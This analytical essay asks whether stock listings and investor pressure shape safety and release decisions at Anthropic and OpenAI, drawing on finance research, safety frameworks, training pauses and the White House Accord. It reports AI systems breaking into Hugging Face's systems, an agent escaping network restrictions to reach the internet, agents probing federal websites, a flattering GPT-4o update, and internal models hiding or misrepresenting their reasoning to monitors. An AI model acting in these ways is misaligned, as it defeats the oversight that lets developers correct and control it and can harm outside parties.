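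Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, dealt with that problem by studying companies that had all applied to list, of which about 1,500 went ahead and about 300 withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the stock market falls just after they file, and such falls have little to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein used those market movements to isolate the effect of listing, and found that it reduced the quality of companies' own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, by about 40%. Skilled inventors left the newly listed companies, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

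An AI developer could lose staff in the same way, since a listing makes many early employees rich enough to leave. If experienced safety researchers left, testing could get worse without anyone deciding to rush a release. But 2026 is many years after the period Bernstein studied, and inventors at those companies did not usually think their work might endanger humanity.

Later studies have weakened the claim that listed companies invest less than private ones. Gilje and Taillard examined 74,670 natural gas projects in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (2016). They found that private companies responded less than listed ones to new opportunities and often sold expensive projects to listed companies that could pay for them. Feldman and colleagues used US tax returns in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021) and found that listed companies invested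 more than similar private ones, mainly because they spent more on research and development.

Training frontier models is more like drilling an expensive gas field than running a typical small private company, so the gas study, which suggests Anthropic will use its new money to build more, is probably the better guide. None of these studies measured safety testing. They make it plausible that quarterly targets affect release decisions, but they cannot establish the size or direction of the effect.

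### How a listing could make releases safer

A listed company has to publish audited annual accounts and quarterly reports. Outsiders can use them to see how much cash a developer has, how soon its computing bills fall due and whether it needs revenue from a new model. This makes it easier to check a developer's claim that it could not afford to delay a release. Accounting rules do not require companies to report safety spending separately, however, so outsiders can learn more from these reports about the pressure to release a model than about the care a developer takes.

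Listing also raises the cost of false statements about safety. People who buy shares covered by a registration statement can recover losses caused by a material falsehood in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had falsely described its safety testing in the S-1, and the share price fell from $83 to $60 when the truth came out, buyers of the roughly 1.1 billion shares it sold could claim up to about $25 billion. For later statements, they would have to show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

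This kind of liability is most effective against specific claims, such as which tests a model passed before release. Judges usually dismiss suits over general ones, such as a company's commitment to safety. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise executives to make fewer specific claims. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", so it has already considered the legal risk of speaking openly.

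The largest benefit of a listing may be the money. The $91.6 billion that Anthropic received from its listing would pay its computing bills for more than 15 months at the coming year's rate. With that much cash, a company can hold back a model without asking investors for help. But it can also spend the money on more chips and take on new commitments, which would renew the pressure to release.

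## What release decisions in 2025 and 2026 show

Developers rarely explain a release in commercial terms, so outsiders have to infer commercial pressure from what a company does and what its staff report. The most useful signs can also have innocent explanations:

| Sign of commercial pressure | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Testers get less time than they had with a comparable model | Automated tests do the same work faster |
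| The company loosens a safety rule that a new model would have broken | Experience showed that the rule was badly designed |
| Employees report that a launch date overrode safety concerns | They saw only part of the decision |
| The company releases a model that failed one of its own checks | The check was unreliable, or the fault was minor |

A failed check is the most direct evidence, but outsiders hear of one only if the company or an employee reveals it.

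A model release shortly before a stock market listing may be a coincidence, because developers release models so often. Anthropic released three major models in the 78 days to November 18, 2026, or one every 26 days. If releases were evenly spaced at that pace, there would be a 38% chance of a release in the ten days before any given date. Including the smaller Claude models that apparently came out in the same weeks raises that chance to 64%.

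The timing of a pause is just as hard to interpret. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a safety pause with rival developers. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Stopping a training run can free chips for paying customers, so a pause might help both safety and sales.

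### Shorter tests at OpenAI in 2025

In the best-known report of shortened testing, the Financial Times wrote on April 11, 2025, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days instead of months to assess a new model's dangers, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model released on April 16. The newspaper attributed the hurry to competition with other developers, although OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round eleven days earlier. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

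Four days after the article, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision of its policy for preventing severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that suited "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model the policy covers goes through automated tests. Slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model, happen periodically or when an internal safety group asks for them.

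OpenAI was open about fitting its tests to its release schedule. This may have reduced safety only slightly if the automated tests catch the same dangers as slower testing would. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but they cannot shorten a study in which people spend weeks attempting laboratory work with the model's help.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days it withdrew the update because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off before the release. It had gone ahead because its formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, and it called this the wrong decision. The testers' warning was informal, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. But OpenAI gave more weight to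 users' approval, which is partly a commercial measure, than to the testers' doubts.

### Anthropic's restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave access to only a few dozen organizations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's revenue run rate had roughly tripled in three months, so it could afford to give up some sales. It was also short of computing power, and a model with few users needs fewer chips. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic would delay a wide release for safety, but it gave up less revenue if it could not have served many more customers anyway.

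A company may keep a model unreleased for reasons other than danger. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to sell.

Customers have also pushed Anthropic to change its safeguards. On September 1 it updated its Fable and Mythos models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer refusals can come from a more accurate filter or from a looser one. In this invented example, each filter receives 10 dangerous requests and 1,000 legitimate ones:

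| | Dangerous requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original filter | 9 | 100 |
| More accurate filter | 9 | 20 |
| Looser filter | 6 | 20 |

Customers would notice the same improvement with either new filter, so their satisfaction is no guide to which kind of change Anthropic made.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

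OpenAI gave these two events as its reasons for slowing down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

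OpenAI's new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, and the company does not plan to pass this on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At that rate, computing that costs a rival without such monitoring $100 million would cost OpenAI about $120 million.

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needed. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting it on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then OpenAI had introduced stricter security controls. Some training of its Astra model continued under these controls, while other work stayed paused until it met the new requirements.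 OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1. It began releasing the model two days later, at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

OpenAI thus wrote some of the requirements while it was preparing to release the model that had to meet them. It may have chosen adequate safeguards, but rules written in advance would have been better evidence of caution, because a company with a model ready to sell has a reason to choose requirements it can meet quickly.

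The second pause followed a training failure on September 20, when an AI agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety argument had assumed the agent could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that training run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The pause ended on October 1.

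OpenAI needed investors at the time. It was on course to burn about $45 billion in cash in 2026, and in late September it was giving investors figures that they could compare with Anthropic's. Its two pauses suggest, but only weakly, that investors did not demand speed above everything else. The pauses cost OpenAI little immediate revenue. Its run rate grew from about $40 billion in August to $50 billion at the end of September, and it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol during the second pause. Investors may also have wanted a pause, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or regulation.

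In August, Anthropic instead published a 186-page report and argued that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The difference between the companies is weak evidence of pressure from investors. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and had reason to avoid an interruption, but OpenAI was planning a listing too, and its pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and the finding about Astra.

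### The November releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Its filing had just shown that growth had slowed, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in the Intelligence Index on October 28. A strong new model could help sell the shares. But Anthropic had a safety reason to wait, because it had warned investors two weeks earlier that its ability to measure whether models were aligned might decline.

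The suspicion that Anthropic hurried the release of Fable 5.2 is based on its date. If the company had brought the launch forward, the interval since its previous release should be unusually short. Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1, while OpenAI took 75 days to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that Anthropic kept to a normal schedule, though one interval cannot rule out that it skipped a test it would otherwise have run.

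OpenAI was under more financial pressure when it released GPT-6.2 on November 17. Its run rate had been flat since September. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the valuation and the amount it was seeking, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Forlini.

A short delay would have cost OpenAI little revenue compared with the cash it held. At the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $12.5 billion below target. If OpenAI expected GPT-6.2 to close the whole gap, each month of delay would have cost about $1 billion, less than 1% of the $130 billion it reportedly had. Investors' confidence may have mattered more, because OpenAI expects to keep spending more than it earns.

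OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and monitoring when staff use the model, and protections against misuse for public release. The dates on which GPT-6.2 passed through these stages would be much better evidence of haste than the launch date.

Early users' complaints about GPT-6.2 are weak evidence of how it performed on safety tests. A model can be frustrating to work with and still be safe, and the GPT-4o update of 2025 was harmful partly because its responses matched what users wanted to hear.

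### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some safety policies let a developer weaken its safeguards because of what a rival has done. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may do so if another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. (High is the level below Critical.) OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

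- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The argument for this clause is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can use an equally capable model that lacks them. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 10%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it further, to 10.5%. OpenAI might reasonably decide that the extra half a percentage point was too small to justify losing customers. But if five developers made the same decision and each added half a point, the chance would rise to 12.5%.

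The third condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company but allows it to come close. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Even without the clause, its safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

The clause was apparently still in force when Astra came out, since OpenAI's September 1 assessment refers readers to the 2025 revision. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra instead of using the clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, introduced in May 2026 to meet legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, operates alongside the Preparedness Framework.

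Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar clause. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Time magazine reported that the third version, adopted in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training whenever safeguards fell behind. Anthropic would instead consider a delay if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

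This makes Anthropic's caution depend partly on its competitive position. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic held the lead among public models for only weeks at a time, so it could often argue that it was not clearly ahead. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, in which Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google described some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Its own adoption of them could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, so Google could justify weaker measures without pointing to a particular rival's release.

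These policies are the clearest written evidence that competition affects safety decisions. They predate Anthropic's listing, and none mentions a duty to investors as a reason to relax safeguards. Anthropic warned in a June 2026 paper, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, that without global coordination, companies would have to make difficult safety decisions under "competitive and geopolitical pressures".

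Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a company might doubt the value of acting alone. Hours after the government cut off Anthropic for refusing some military uses, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for surveillance.

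### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

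Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products based on the models' work, for example in science or mathematics. Under this proposal, a model could still escape or sabotage research inside the company.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

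Many of the people Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Their accounts deserve some weight because employees own shares and could lose money if their company held back a model. But people who agree with management have less reason to talk to a reporter, and two dozen sources cannot show how common these fears are among thousands of staff.

The article also contains evidence of restraint. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. The employees were mostly predicting what executives would do under pressure, not describing a dangerous model that executives had already released against advice.

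In a September article on an Anthropic researcher's resignation, Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees were more concerned. Fear of competitors could lead to a release even if no investor demands one, because executives who believe a rival would be more dangerous may think that staying ahead is the responsible choice.

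### The White House Accord

If fear of rivals discourages developers from delaying releases, a rule that applied to all of them might help. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They agreed to several layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord includes no penalties and doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI.

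Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. So the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they might be expected to apply.

An auditor with enough access could compare a test's planned and actual length, or find out whether a model failed a check before its release. Outsiders now lack this evidence and would get it only if the audit's findings became public. An auditor chosen by the company might also hesitate to embarrass it.

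Audits do less to reduce the cost of waiting, because an accord that checks each company's controls but leaves release dates free does not make rivals wait too. Suppose a month of extra testing would save a developer $400 million in expected accident costs but lose it $500 million in sales, including $200 million to rivals. If every developer had to wait the same month, the loss would fall to $300 million and the testing would be worthwhile.

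Gan's calculations include a stricter system, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. In that example, the system lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Those figures are the forecasters' judgments, and no country has tried such a system. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors but does not cap the risk a company may take.

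The developers have called for more than the accord requires. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the signing, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has also said it will work for international standards on when development should slow or stop. President Trump, however, told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

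A voluntary rule would also leave out Amazon, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which did not sign the accord and could keep releasing models while its members delayed theirs. This would matter less if their models were well behind the frontier, because customers who needed the best model would have less reason to switch to them.

### Investors, competitors and listed companies

The evidence that competitors affect safety decisions is much stronger than the evidence that investors do. The evidence about competitors includes OpenAI's and Google's written policies, Anthropic's warnings, and testimony from employees. There is no record of an investor asking for a shorter test or an earlier release in any of the decisions described here.

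Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, spoke in favor of clear regulation during a dispute in June over the government's role in deciding who could use frontier models. He told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". His remark suggests that investors can dislike uncertainty more than delay, though an investor could say this in public and still push for speed in private.

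Investors' influence may also be invisible because executives anticipate it. A chief executive who knows that a weak quarter would spoil a funding round does not need a shareholder to say so. The GPT-6.2 release fits this account best, since OpenAI was missing its revenue target and trying to raise money. The strongest evidence against this account is that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, when it also needed investors' support.

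Decisions at listed and unlisted developers do not differ in any consistent way:

| Decision | Listed developer | Unlisted developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released a model before publishing its safety documentation | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about three weeks before (2025) | xAI, Grok 4, about six weeks before (2025) |
| Opened a model or its strongest abilities to selected users first | Google, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Anthropic, Mythos Preview; OpenAI, Astra's hacking abilities |
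| Publicly announced a pause in frontier training over safety | No case described here | OpenAI, twice in 2026 |

The first row concerns when the companies published their documentation, but they may have completed the tests earlier. In the second row, Google may have restricted access because of a chip shortage rather than safety concerns.

OpenAI's pauses are the only apparent difference, but they do not show that being unlisted made OpenAI more cautious, because Anthropic was also unlisted in August and decided not to pause. The two companies had different safety incidents, internal rules and amounts of cash, any of which could explain their decisions.

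Comparing Anthropic before and after its listing would avoid some of these problems, but by December 5 its shares had been trading for only 16 days. Fable 5.2 came out before the listing, so the next version of Fable will be the first that Anthropic releases as a public company.
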